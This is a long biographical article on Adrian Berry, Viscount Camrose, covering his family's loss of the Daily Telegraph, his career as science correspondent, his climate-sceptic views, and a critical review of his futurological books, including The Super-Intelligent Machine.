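# Adrian Berry, Viscount Camrose: science correspondent and writer on the future

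## Who was Adrian Berry, and how was his family connected with the Daily Telegraph?

Adrian Michael Berry, fourth Viscount Camrose (1937–2016), was a British journalist who wrote popular books about science and the future. From 1977 to 1996 he was science correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, the London newspaper that his grandfather had bought and his father had run. His 1983 book *The Super-Intelligent Machine* is an early popular work on intelligent machines. The term "super-intelligent machine" generally means one whose intellectual ability exceeds that of humans.

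Berry was the elder son of Michael Berry, later Lord Hartwell, and Lady Pamela Smith, and he married into the Sulzberger family, owners of *The New York Times*. Sources differ on whether he died on 18 or 19 April 2016. History of Parliament's *Peerage Holding* lists his tenure of the title as ending on 19 April.

Berry spent his career at the *Telegraph*, which his family controlled from January 1928 until December 1985. For more than half of his time as science correspondent, he worked for a Canadian proprietor, Conrad Black.

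### How the Berrys came to own the paper

William Berry, Adrian's grandfather, came from Merthyr Tydfil in South Wales and started on a local paper at about fourteen. According to a 1971 biography by Herbert Grimsditch, which The Peerage reproduces, he moved to London in 1898, spent three months out of work, and in 1901 launched a trade magazine called *Advertising World* with £100 borrowed from his elder brother. He is supposed to have written every word of the first issue. His younger brother Gomer joined him on the business side, and until 1936 the two men shared a bank account from which either could draw without asking the other. They sold the magazine at a good price and went on to buy the *Sunday Times* in 1915, the *Financial Times* in 1919, and then a string of provincial papers with a partner, Lord Iliffe, but they still had no serious London daily.

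The *Telegraph* had once claimed the largest circulation in the world. By 1927 its circulation had fallen to 84,000, according to Gavin Fuller's *Story of the Daily Telegraph* (2016), and its owner, Lord Burnham, could not pay for the new presses it needed. Burnham offered the paper to the Berrys. News of the sale came out on 23 December 1927. According to Grimsditch, the new owners took over on 1 January 1928, but Gale's *Chronology of Key Events* dates the purchase to 18 January.

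Fuller and the chronology both put the price at £1.2 million, but they belong to the same archive project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Adrian's sister Harriet Cullen wrote in The Spectator's *How my family loved* (2025) that the brothers paid "the equivalent of £3.8 million". That is too high for the price in 1928 money and much too low for its value today. The family had exactly that sum on loan to the company in 1987, so the two figures may have been confused.

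The new owners kept the editor, installed modern presses and, in December 1930, halved the price to a penny. Sales doubled to 200,000 almost at once and passed 750,000 by 1939. In 1937 the partners divided their holdings, mainly because each had a growing family to provide for, and William Berry kept the *Telegraph*. He became Baron Camrose in 1929 and Viscount Camrose in 1941.

### Lord Hartwell

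Camrose died in June 1954. His eldest son, Seymour, inherited the title and became chairman, but his second son, Michael, became editor-in-chief, a post that at the *Telegraph* belonged to the proprietor and ranked above the editor. Cullen says Michael got the post because Seymour had taken to drink. The brothers did not get on, and they shouted so loudly on the fifth floor that Michael's secretary had a baize door fitted to her office.

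Michael Berry founded the *Sunday Telegraph*, which first appeared on 5 February 1961 and lost money for years before it became established. In 1968 the Labour prime minister Harold Wilson made him a life peer, as Lord Hartwell. A life peerage gives its holder a seat in the House of Lords but, unlike a hereditary peerage, does not pass to his heirs.

Hartwell's staff generally liked him but could not talk to him. According to Ronald Stevens in *A Different Sort of Tory*, a review of a later editor's memoirs, Hartwell drove to Fleet Street in a Mini, went straight up to his office, sent down a stream of mostly nit-picking memos and never met most of his staff. The foreign correspondent Ronald Payne (1996) thought him the best newspaperman of the press lords he had served. Payne also remembered a car journey in Paris with Hartwell and the young Adrian, whom Hartwell had sent there to learn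 French. As Hartwell opened the car door, a passing Citroën hit it and threw him against the windscreen, and Adrian could not come up with the French for sticking-plaster.

Adrian's mother, Lady Pamela, was a well-known political hostess. In *Did she control the Daily Telegraph?*, Lexden (2025) reads Cullen's biography of her as showing that she pestered her husband with her opinions but he went on running the paper as he saw fit. The biography does not support the belief, held by many politicians, that she decided what the paper printed.

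### How the family lost it

The *Telegraph* sold more than 1.5 million copies a day in 1978–79, when a labour dispute shut *The Times* for eleven months. Readers began to leave when *The Times* returned. The *Telegraph* also lost whole editions to strikes by its own print unions, and its worn-out presses produced pages full of misprints. In response, Hartwell set out to build two new printing plants, one in Manchester and one in London's docklands, under a redevelopment scheme that he later costed at £100 million.

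The company did not have the money. To raise capital, it had sold the freehold of its Fleet Street building in 1984 for £15 million and leased the building back at just over £1 million a year. But as Stevens relates, Hartwell and his managers had also agreed to pay for modernising it, and the work used up most of the proceeds. In April 1985 the company announced a share issue. Investors in the City of London would not put up enough, according to The Independent's *City* column, and Hartwell had little option but to look elsewhere.

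He found Conrad Black, a Toronto businessman whom few people in Britain had heard of. Black paid £10 million for 14 per cent of the shares, with a condition that proved more important than the shares themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Canadian takes a flier on Fleet Street*, from July 1985, described it as a right of first refusal over the Berry family's holding. Hellier (1995), in *Hartwell share sale ends Telegraph link*, called it an option to take control if the paper needed fresh capital. On either description, Hartwell risked losing control of the paper if it ran short of money again.

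It ran short within months. In a letter to *The Spectator*, *Black gold* (1987), Hartwell wrote that at seven o'clock one evening in October 1985 the banks told him they would put the company into liquidation unless he produced the last part of a family loan by three the next afternoon. Six weeks later Black supplied the missing millions. Stevens puts this second payment at £20 million, bringing the total for control of two national newspapers to £30 million.

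Control passed to Black on 12 December 1985. *Paper changes owner* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the half-year accounts released with the announcement showed a loss instead of the profit the company had forecast. According to Time's *Press* report, Black had added 35 per cent to his original 14. The family's share fell from 57 per cent to 20.

Hartwell wrote his letter because the magazine had said that Black "bought" the *Telegraph* from him. His point was that the family had not sold out, but that Black had put money into the company and taken control in return. This helps to explain why a former city editor of the *Sunday Telegraph* reckoned that Hartwell gave away "nearly £900 million". Colin Welch, once the *Telegraph*'s deputy editor, quoted that figure in *The trouble with Welch*, his review of Duff Hart-Davis's history *The House the Berrys Built* (1990).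 The sum must be a valuation made after the company recovered. The banks were ready to liquidate it in the autumn of 1985, and the titles fetched £665 million when they next changed hands, in 2004.

Most of those who have written about the collapse blame Hartwell. A reviewer of Hart-Davis's book in the London Review of Books concluded from it that the "patrician amateurism" of Hartwell and his business managers had brought the papers to the edge of bankruptcy, and Stevens flatly blamed managerial incompetence. Fuller gives more weight to the unions. They were certainly a large part of the trouble, but every paper in Fleet Street had trouble with them, and Hartwell himself agreed to the lease and to Black's terms. Welch, who had his own grievances against Hartwell, admitted that he and his colleagues had always assumed the money was in safe hands, but he still called Hartwell one of the straightest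 men he had ever met.

Some accounts, including Cullen's, date the loss to 1986. Hartwell stayed on as chairman and editor-in-chief after the takeover, but in the following months he discovered that these positions carried little authority. Black's chief executive, Andrew Knight, told managers not to take instructions from Hartwell and chose new editors for both papers without consulting him. Hartwell retired in September 1987.

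The family sold its last 5 per cent to Black in December 1995. When the papers came up for sale again after Black's downfall, The Media Leader's *Former Owners Mount Bid To Win Back Telegraph* reported that Adrian's younger brother, Nicholas, was preparing an offer of £500 million. The brothers David and Frederick Barclay bought the papers instead.

### The Camrose title

Seymour, the second viscount, died in February 1995, and the title passed to his brother Hartwell, who was 83. Hartwell disclaimed it the next month, and Adrian Berry later inherited it.

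The *Peerage Act 1963* allows a person who succeeds to a hereditary peerage to give it up within twelve months by delivering a document to the Lord Chancellor. The decision is irrevocable but binds only the person who makes it. It also does not speed up the succession, so when Hartwell disclaimed the title in 1995, Adrian still had to wait for his father's death to inherit it. Nobody held the title for the next six years. Hartwell kept his place in Parliament because his life peerage was a separate title. UK Parliament's *Lord Hartwell* page lists him as a crossbencher, a member of no party, from 1968 until he died.

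Hartwell died on 3 April 2001, and Adrian Berry became the fourth Viscount Camrose at 63. Library catalogues are more likely to list him under Berry than under Camrose because *The Super-Intelligent Machine* had come out nearly eighteen years earlier.

The inheritance did not bring Berry a seat in the House of Lords, as it would have before November 1999. The *House of Lords Act 1999* ended the right of hereditary peers to sit there, except for ninety of them and the holders of two ceremonial offices. According to its official notes, the exclusion covers future holders of a title as well as present ones. Berry therefore had the rank and form of address, and he kept the right to vote in House of Commons elections or stand in them. To sit in the Lords, a hereditary peer had to receive a life peerage or win a by-election when one of the ninety places fell vacant.

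Berry's son Jonathan, the fifth viscount, won such a by-election in 2022 and was the UK minister for artificial intelligence and intellectual property from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose* entry for those years therefore refers to him, not to the science writer. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* abolished the remaining hereditary places in April 2026, and Jonathan returned to the Lords that June with a life peerage.

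## How did a history graduate become a science correspondent, and what did he write?

Adrian Berry went from Eton to Christ Church, Oxford, where he took a degree in modern history in 1959. He spent most of the next decade as a general and financial journalist. He got his first science job in 1968 at the *Daily Telegraph*, when he was about thirty and his father was editor-in-chief.

### From Walsall to Houston

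*Berry, Adrian M. 1937-*, a reference entry on Encyclopedia.com, has the fullest list of Berry's early jobs. He began in 1960 as a reporter on the *Walsall Observer*, a local paper in the English Midlands, and moved the next year to the *Birmingham Post* as a subeditor, checking and cutting other people's copy. In 1962 he became a financial analyst at the magazine *Investors Chronicle*. He then reported in the United States, for the *New York Herald Tribune* in 1964–65 and for *Time* magazine, from Los Angeles and Washington, until 1967.

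Berry's start on a local paper, year with company accounts and three years in America look more like the training of a future newspaper owner than of a science correspondent. He was the elder son, and his sister Harriet Cullen recalled in The Spectator that their father and uncle had both served long apprenticeships in the north of England before they ran the *Telegraph*. That he was being prepared to own the paper is only a guess, since plenty of British reporters with no newspaper to inherit also started in the provinces.

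Berry joined the *Telegraph*'s science staff in 1968. Cullen says he covered the first Moon landing in July 1969, and Berry recalled it long afterwards in a *Telegraph* article, *The real giant leap for mankind*. He described some 400 journalists in a vast press room in Houston, staring at a grainy picture of an empty lunar plain. *Eagle* had landed, but the astronauts had not yet come out, and the deadlines in London were close. His *Telegraph* colleague Anthony Michaelis bit through his cigar and scattered sparks over their table. A German reporter asked Berry how high the command module was orbiting, and was unhappy with the answer of "about 60" miles because his editor always wanted two decimal places.

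Berry's article was mainly about a story he had missed. In the last minutes of the descent, too much data reached *Eagle*'s computer, and somebody called out that it was "in a dither". The reporters had no idea which computer this was, because they had skipped the technical parts of the press releases. *Eagle* had to carry its own programmable computer because a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, which was too long for the crew to rely on Houston for urgent calculations of height and speed. Berry came to think this computer mattered more than anything the astronauts found on the surface. Most computers of the time filled a room, and within eight years people could buy one for the home. Berry probably gives Apollo too much credit, since American missile programmes were also paying manufacturers to shrink their circuits.

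### The science post and the family

Berry left the science staff in 1970. His next listed job, at the *Sunday Telegraph*, began in 1972, and it is unclear what he did in between. In 1977 he returned to the daily paper as science correspondent.

It is also unclear who chose him. His father still ran the paper, so the family name probably made some difference. But Berry also had relevant experience. He had been a journalist for about seventeen years, including two on the paper's science staff, and had published a book on the distant future of space travel in 1974. Someone from outside the family with the same record would have been a reasonable candidate, though perhaps not the only one.

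Family ownership explains much less about how long he stayed. Berry kept his job for another ten years or so after Conrad Black's takeover, although the new management replaced both editors. It is more likely that his editors found him useful than that the family's remaining shares protected him, since Black's managers had not left his father alone. Roger Highfield also wrote about science for the paper in those years and became its science editor.

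### What the fellowships meant

Berry became a Fellow of the Royal Astronomical Society in 1973, according to *Berry, Adrian M*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. He was then working at the *Sunday Telegraph*, a year before his first book about space and four years before he became a science correspondent. His interest in astronomy therefore did not come from the correspondent's job.

The society is Britain's learned body for astronomy and geophysics, and its Fellows are its members. Under the current rules, set out in the Royal Astronomical Society's *How to join*, anyone over eighteen can apply with a reference from a Fellow or from an independent person who knows about their involvement with the subject. The society's Council decides on applications and holds elections six times a year. The rules allow for students, committed amateurs and people who serve the wider interests of astronomy,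 and count work in the media as professional work. The rules may have been different in 1973, but a journalist who wrote about space would qualify today without having done any research.

The title of Fellow of the Royal Astronomical Society can mislead because most people who hold it are scientists. *About the Royal Astronomical Society*, a page from the Astronomische Gesellschaft, the German astronomers' society, puts the membership at more than 4,000, primarily professional astronomers and geophysicists. The title is also easy to confuse with fellowship of the Royal Society, an honour for distinguished scientific work that Berry did not hold.

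He was a senior fellow of the British Interplanetary Society from 1986. The society, made up of space enthusiasts and engineers, promotes the exploration and use of space. Fellowship now requires three years of continuous membership and either a relevant degree, three years of relevant professional experience, or a contribution that the society's council considers important, according to its *Apply for Fellowship*. Berry was also a Fellow of the Royal Geographical Society. All three fellowships are good evidence of a long and serious interest, but none shows that he did research.

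Some reference works make Berry look like a scientist. *Berry, Adrian M* lists his astronomical and interplanetary fellowships under "Career", where a reader could mistake them for posts at a research institute. *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* gives his occupations as "Writer, journalist, columnist, and scientist", the last of which is wrong.

### How he wrote

Berry thought jargon was one of the main things keeping science out of newspapers. The science writer David Bradley gives an example in Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*. Bradley had won a young science writers' prize run by the *Telegraph* with the British Association, which promotes science to the public, and the prize included a trip to a scientific conference in Boston. Berry treated the group to a lobster dinner, where he said that chemistry stories were always hard to place, partly because of the language and partly because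 of the subject's image. Bradley then began to explain chirality, the property of molecules that can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Berry interrupted to ask what "chirality" meant. Bradley said "handedness", and Berry told him to use that word instead. In his *Telegraph* article on the subject, Bradley used "handedness" throughout and mentioned the technical term once, as an aside.

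After years on the job, Berry may already have known what chirality was. Either way, his question made Bradley produce the plain word himself, and Bradley says that it improved his writing.

Berry's own articles have the same plainness, along with a good deal of showmanship. *Martian Invasion* (Berry, 1999), a piece for *The Spectator*, opens with polar bears and describes a plan by the Mars Society, an American group of space enthusiasts, to put six volunteers on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic for more than a year to rehearse life on Mars. Nasa had once costed a Mars expedition at $270 billion, assuming that the ship would carry all the fuel for its return. Robert Zubrin, the society's president, wanted to send an unmanned craft ahead to make fuel out of carbon dioxide in the Martian atmosphere, so that the crew could travel in a much lighter ship, for perhaps $20 billion. Berry made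 the difference clear to readers who knew nothing about rockets by comparing the Nasa plan to a motorist who does not believe in petrol stations and fills the boot and spare seats with cans of fuel until the car can barely move.

Berry also used the comparison to argue Zubrin's case. He called Nasa "spendthrift" and included no engineer's objection that nobody had yet made fuel on Mars, or that the crew's lives would depend on the machinery working. He wrote more as an advocate of space travel than as a reporter. That is fair enough in a magazine opinion piece, but readers would not have learned from it that the lower cost estimate was the contested one.

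He could also be careless with facts. In the same article he attributed *The Martian Chronicles* to Edgar Rice Burroughs, the creator of Tarzan, but the book is by Ray Bradbury, as New Zealand Geographic's *Mars attracts* states. He described the volunteers' three-storey habitat as 28 feet wide with a floor area of 12,000 square feet, but three circular floors of that width come to less than 2,000. In his article on the Moon landing, Berry wrote that John von Neumann built the early computer ENIAC at Princeton, but John Mauchly and Presper Eckert led the work at the University of Pennsylvania. He also wrote that the astronauts were "hurtling" round the Moon at 20 feet per second, which is a little under 14 miles an hour. The speed in a low lunar orbit is about a mile a second. A quick check or a little arithmetic would have caught these mistakes, but two articles are a small sample, and both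 come from after his time as science correspondent, when he may have had less help from subeditors.

*Martian Invasion* also contains a different kind of error, one that is harder to attribute to haste. Mars was once warmer and wetter, and Berry explained this by supposing that the planet had orbited closer to the Sun until something, perhaps a giant asteroid, flung it outwards. He was tentative about the asteroid but wrote as though the evidence for the closer orbit were strong. Planetary scientists explain the change mainly by the loss of most of the Martian atmosphere, much of which escaped into space. Berry liked to explain things by violent astronomical events, and he did so again in his writing on climate.

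### The collected columns

Berry's newspaper pieces fill four books. The *Telegraph* published the first two, *From Apes to Astronauts* (1980 or 1981) and *High Skies and Yellow Rain* (1983 or 1984); catalogues differ on the dates. "Yellow rain" was the alleged poison that the United States, in 1981, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying on villagers in South-East Asia. Biologists later argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

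The outside publisher Harrap brought out *Ice With Your Evolution* in 1986, with drawings by Nicholas Garland, the *Telegraph*'s cartoonist. The science writer Matt Ridley reviewed it in the *Telegraph*, and *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* quotes his review. Ridley thought Berry was strongest on astronomy and "most engagingly eccentric on code-breaking", but weakest "where he gets politically angry", which he did about military research, pollution and the effect of technology on jobs. Berry's family had already lost control of the paper when the book came out, which may have made it easier to print a frank review there.

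Berry's last and most substantial collection, *Galileo and the Dolphins*, came out in 1996, at the end of his time as science correspondent. It contains about eighty short pieces, most of them three pages long, and three quizzes. His background in history shows in the longest part, "In Search of the Past", which has chapters on Napoleon as an archaeologist, the faking of the Turin Shroud, volcanoes and revolutions, and the astronomer Edmond Halley. Another part, on technology, includes "Cars without Drivers" and "The Daily Me". Berry also included a piece called "When Dense Prose Fogs the Issue", so the advice he gave Bradley over dinner was evidently a settled opinion.

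Berry put a chapter called "The Hot Air of Albert Gore" under the heading "Strange Beliefs", among chapters on the paranormal and eccentric theories of the universe. Gore was then vice-president of the United States and the best-known politician campaigning about global warming. The chapter's title and placement alone make Berry's low opinion of Gore fairly clear.

### After the science post

Berry probably stepped down in 1996, though Bradley and *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* both give 1997. The earlier date appears in the note printed with his article on the Moon landing and in a notice from the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank that he advised. The two share most of their wording, so they probably come from a single text, and quite possibly from Berry himself. The author biography in LibraryThing's *Adrian Berry (1937–2016)* also fits 1996, since it gives him nineteen years at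 the *Telegraph* and describes him as working mainly on books from that year.

The *Telegraph* made him consulting editor (science), and he went on contributing to the paper while he wrote his books. He wrote a monthly column, "Berry's Viewpoint", for the magazine *Astronomy Now*, and another about the night sky for the *Telegraph*. He was still writing the *Telegraph* column at 77, a little over a year before he died. The *Telegraph* dated its obituary 19 April 2016, which slightly favours 18 April as the day of his death.

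### Climate change

In *Martian Invasion*, Berry described how settlers might warm Mars by releasing carbon dioxide to trap the Sun's heat, and remarked in passing that a greenhouse effect was undesirable on Earth. So in 1999 he accepted that carbon dioxide could warm a planet, and apparently also that this could do harm.

The Global Warming Policy Foundation, which opposes most government policies to limit warming, began work in November 2009 under Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor. A few months later it announced that Berry was among seven "eminent scientists and economists" joining its Academic Advisory Council, though he was neither a scientist nor an economist. According to the foundation, every member received its studies and reports in draft for comment. Ridley, who had complained of Berry's political anger over pollution, sat on the same council.

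Bob Ward, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, had criticised the council before Berry joined it. DeSmog's *Global Warming Policy Foundation (GWPF)* quotes him as saying that some of the names came "straight from the Who's Who of current climate change sceptics", and that the foundation would feed material into the debate without proper scrutiny. The council did review drafts, but this was weak scrutiny if the reviewers mostly shared the foundation's outlook. Some members were academics who had published on climate, such as the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, but Berry was a journalist who had done no research in the field.

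On 1 February 2015 he argued in his *Sunday Telegraph* astronomy column that climate change had less to do with carbon dioxide than with "violent outbursts of energy" that the solar system meets as it travels through the Milky Way. Henrik Svensmark and Nir Shaviv, two astrophysicists who joined the council after him, have a similar hypothesis. They propose that cosmic rays, fast particles largely from exploded stars, help clouds to form, so the Earth cools when more of them arrive and warms when fewer do.

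This explanation of recent warming has serious problems. The solar system takes more than 200 million years to go round the galaxy, so its surroundings change far too slowly to account for warming that has mostly happened since the 1970s. Cosmic rays also vary over shorter periods, because the Sun's magnetic field deflects some of them, but measurements since the 1950s show no long-term trend that matches the warming. Extra energy from the Sun does not explain the warming either, because satellite measurements show that the Sun's output has not risen since 1978.

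Carbon dioxide does fit the observations. Its concentration in the air has risen by more than 40 per cent since before the industrial revolution, and the chemical make-up of the added carbon points to fossil fuels as the source. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as physicists expect when greenhouse gases hold heat lower down. A stronger Sun would have warmed both. More than a year before Berry's column, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded with at least 95 per cent confidence that human activity was the main cause of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century.

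## What did his books say about the future and about computers?

Between 1974 and 1999 Berry published four books about the future of people in space and one about computers. They are works of futurology, the attempt to forecast the long-term future from present science, technology and social trends. In the space books he expected growth to continue for centuries and carry people to other stars. His views on computers are harder to establish because the writers who summarised his other books did not describe the contents of the computer book.

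### The Next Ten Thousand Years

In the early 1970s many people in the West feared that industrial society would soon exhaust the planet. The best-known forecast, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model to argue that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years and probably end in a sudden decline. Berry took the opposite view in *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974). Frederic Golden, reviewing Berry's next book for Time, called him "an incorrigible optimist" who had disputed "today's Cassandras". Neither Golden nor the earlier book's Goodreads reviewers name the Cassandras, so it is unclear whether Berry answered Meadows directly.

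Those readers say he began by attacking forecasts that energy and raw materials would run out. He thought people could rely on nuclear fusion and plastics when oil and metals became scarce. One reader invites others to spot the problem, presumably that manufacturers make most plastics from oil. With enough cheap energy, chemists could instead make plastics from the carbon in the air, but nobody had a working fusion power station to supply that energy. The same reader noticed that Berry cited scarcity again whenever he needed a reason for some huge project, such as colonies on the Moon.

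The next step was to make other planets habitable. Berry thought Mars would be expensive because its atmosphere is so thin, and he preferred Venus, where algae scattered in the air would consume the carbon dioxide. The astronomer Carl Sagan had proposed much the same in 1961, before anyone knew how thick Venus's atmosphere was. By the end of 1970 a Soviet lander had shown that the surface pressure was about ninety times the Earth's. Algae also need water, as another Goodreads reader points out, and Venus has hardly any.

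After that, people would take Jupiter apart and use the material to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that would catch nearly all its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested the idea in 1960, estimated that dismantling and rearranging Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years.

Simple arithmetic shows why a believer in unending growth would want such a thing. In 1974 people used energy at a rate of roughly 8 trillion watts. If that had risen by only 1 per cent a year, it would have matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about a thousand years, and the whole output of the Sun after about 3,200. By the end of Berry's ten thousand years, people would have needed more power than all the stars in the observable universe produce. Berry may not have had a constant rate in mind, but growth at anything like the modern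 pace has to stop long before then. Growth therefore has limits, although he could reasonably say that they were much further off than the pessimists thought.

Berry ended the book with Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who urged people to study nature by experiment in order to gain power over it. He thought Bacon had done much to advance mechanisation, and he wrote that no ruler could defy "Bacon's law of progress". His examples were Hitler, who drove scientists out of Germany, and Mao, who changed course when he saw that he was ruining China. "The Baconian scheme can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped," Berry wrote. He warned that those who challenged it risked the kind of response Japan's leaders received with the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

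Two dictators are weak evidence for a law of history, and Hitler is a poor example of a ruler who rejected machines. His engineers built the V-2 rocket, and some of them later designed the rocket that took the Apollo astronauts to the Moon.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berry, Adrian* describes the book as a bestseller. Reviewers liked its scale more than its reasoning. The novelist Brian Aldiss, quoted in *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-*, enjoyed it "as a sort of science fiction" but thought that as a forecast it was "too carelessly littered with assumptions". A critic for *Choice*, the American library review journal, found no fault with the science but thought some of the extrapolations were shaky. Aldiss was the better judge, because the plan for Venus was doubtful science even in 1974.

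### The Iron Sun

Nothing can travel through space faster than light, which takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. In 1974 Berry suggested that ships might get round this limit by passing through holes in space, and in *The Iron Sun* (1977) he explained how people might build such holes.

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Berry proposed making one by collecting an enormous mass of iron in space. The iron's gravity would pull in more matter until the whole mass collapsed. *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* quotes his prediction that, "probably within the next 250 years", a ship would be able to vanish into one black hole and reappear "the very next instant" in another.

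The idea of a tunnel predates Berry's work. In 1935 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen found that the equations for what physicists now call a black hole can also describe a bridge between two regions of space, known as a wormhole. In the 1970s some scientists speculated that a ship could use one.

But Robert Fuller and John Wheeler showed in 1962 that the bridge pinches shut before even a ray of light can cross it. The bridge is also a feature of an idealised black hole that has always existed. A black hole that forms from collapsing matter, as Berry's would, has no bridge. The equations for a spinning black hole seem to allow a way past the centre, but physicists expect that radiation falling in would gain so much energy there that it would destroy the passage.

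Berry's traveller would also have no way out, because nothing can escape from the black hole at the far end. The ship would have to emerge from a white hole, a theoretical object that matter can leave but not enter, and astronomers have never seen one. In 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out what a wormhole would need for people to cross it. Something with negative energy would have to hold the wormhole open, and nobody knows how to obtain nearly enough of it.

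Building the black hole would require a mass of iron at least two or three times the mass of the Sun, because a smaller mass would not collapse into a black hole under its own gravity. All the planets together have less than a seven-hundredth of the Sun's mass. A black hole of that size would also kill anyone who approached it, because its gravity would pull so much harder on a traveller's feet than on the head that the body would be torn apart before the ship got in.

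Reviewers disagreed. R. A. Sokolov, in the *New York Times Book Review*, called Berry's plan a "highly plausible and gripping scenario" and praised his account of Einstein's physics. The physicist Derek Raine, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, thought Berry could explain science clearly when he chose to, but regretted that the book was "so entirely misconceived". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "lively if not altogether rigorous". Raine was right about the central proposal, and some of the reasons were already in print when Berry wrote.

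### The Super-Intelligent Machine

Jonathan Cape, which had published both earlier books, brought out *The Super-Intelligent Machine: An Electronic Odyssey* in London in 1983. It has 182 pages, including an index and a five-page bibliography, according to Open Library's *The super-intelligent machine* (1983). Librarians classed it under computing and artificial intelligence, so it is non-fiction despite its subtitle. *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* dates it to 1982, perhaps because the Library of Congress gave it a catalogue number that year.

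The catalogues do not show what Berry thought the computers of 1983 could do, how or when he expected machines to overtake people, or whether he looked forward to it. The two reference works that discuss his space books in some detail list this one without describing it. The reviewers of *The Next Ten Thousand Years* do not mention thinking machines either, though a short review could easily leave out a chapter on them.

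Berry was early among popular writers on the idea in the book's title, but not the first. The British mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still more capable successor, which could do the same again, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. The psychologist Christopher Evans had brought "ultra-intelligent machines" to a wide British readership in *The Mighty Micro* (1979).

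The clearest evidence of his view of machine intelligence is a letter he wrote five years after the book. It ended an argument in The Spectator (1988), where Myles Harris had described a visit to the Turing Institute, an artificial intelligence research centre in Glasgow. Harris explained the mathematician Alan Turing's test, which treats a machine as able to think if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Dr Mowforth, a researcher at the institute, told Harris, "We are not trying to create intelligence." Their more modest aim was to capture human thinking in machines.

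Matthew Huntbach called the article "a load of cobblers" in his letter to The Spectator, *Mind my bytes* (1988). He was about to submit a doctoral thesis on rule induction, the technique of getting a computer to derive general rules from examples. He gave the example of a computer that searches the records of cancer patients and finds that unusually many of them share some factor. In his view, the computer had only done a great deal of arithmetic very quickly for a statistician, even if one might say it had "discovered" a rule. He wrote that machines had hardly progressed at all in discovering how to do things.

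In *Cobbling up thought*, Berry (1988) replied that they had "progressed mightily". He pointed to a draughts program that regularly beat its programmer, A. L. Samuel of IBM, to a computer that had defeated the world backgammon champion, and to chess programs that could beat everyone except grandmasters. He argued that good chess requires "genuine 'thinking'", because programmers tell the machine only the rules and the object of the game, and it works out for itself how to win.

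Samuel's program was a good answer to Huntbach, since it improved partly by playing against itself and adjusting how it scored positions. The backgammon match was a weaker answer, because Hans Berliner, who wrote the winning program, admitted that it had been lucky with the dice. Berry was wrong about the chess programs of 1988. Their programmers had written the search method and most of the rules for judging a position, and the machines won mainly by examining far more moves than a person could.

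He also misdated his best quotation. He wrote that three scientists had "recently" declared in an IBM journal that machines able to beat grandmasters would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon almost certainly made this remark, in that journal in 1958, thirty years earlier. Their wording was also more cautious. They wrote that a successful chess machine "would seem to have" done so, which Berry changed to "will have".

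Chess machines improved quickly. Deep Thought, a computer built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game less than six months after Berry's letter. In May 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Grey (1997) wondered in *Machines move beyond human calculation* whether the intelligent computer of the film *2001* was about to become real. An article in The Independent argued that it was not. Kasparov might consider 500 relevant sequences of moves, while Deep Blue searched about 100 billion and was worse at telling which mattered. On this view, a machine can get a better result than a person without thinking as a person does.

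That is a strong objection to Berry's use of chess as proof of thought, but he was right that the machine he described was possible, though nobody had built one in 1988. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games or advice. AlphaZero learned by playing itself millions of times, and then beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Its designers supplied the learning method, but it developed its own style of play.

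The only forecast in the letter that indicates timing is Berliner's. Berry quoted him as saying that a machine which mastered chess "could soon be adapted" to manage much of human affairs. Deep Blue could do nothing of the kind, and IBM retired it after the match. By late 2026, AI systems could write large computer programs and prove difficult theorems, but their makers had built them by training neural networks, programs that learn from examples, on huge quantities of text, rather than by adapting a chess machine. Work on chess contributed something, since developers also train these systems by trial and error, as AlphaZero's designers did. Berliner was wrong about how and how soon machines would advance, although the optimists were right about how capable they could become.

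Berry quoted Berliner with obvious approval and mentioned no danger in letting a machine manage human affairs. But he was writing a short letter to win an argument about whether machines could think, so he may have had worries that he left out.

### The Next 500 Years and The Giant Leap

Berry returned to computers in *The Next 500 Years* (1995). According to *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-*, he expected people to store their personalities on computer disks and transfer them to other human brains or to robots, making themselves in effect immortal. The forecast still has more than 460 years to run. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not by itself amount to a personality. There is also a philosophical problem that more computing power would not solve.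 If the original person is still alive when the copy wakes up in a robot, there are two people, and the original will still die.

Most of the book is about the Earth and space. Berry expected farming of the seas to become common, and raw materials from space to make people much richer. He also predicted another ice age within five centuries, which he thought people could hold off by using giant orbiting mirrors to direct more sunlight at the Earth. The slow changes in the Earth's orbit that help to start ice ages make one unlikely so soon, and the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air makes it even less likely.

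The starships in this book stay below the speed of light. Automatic craft driven by antimatter would go first to make planets habitable, and people would follow at up to seven-tenths of light speed. At that speed the trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would take a little over six years by clocks on Earth and about four and a half by clocks on board, because time passes more slowly for fast-moving travellers.

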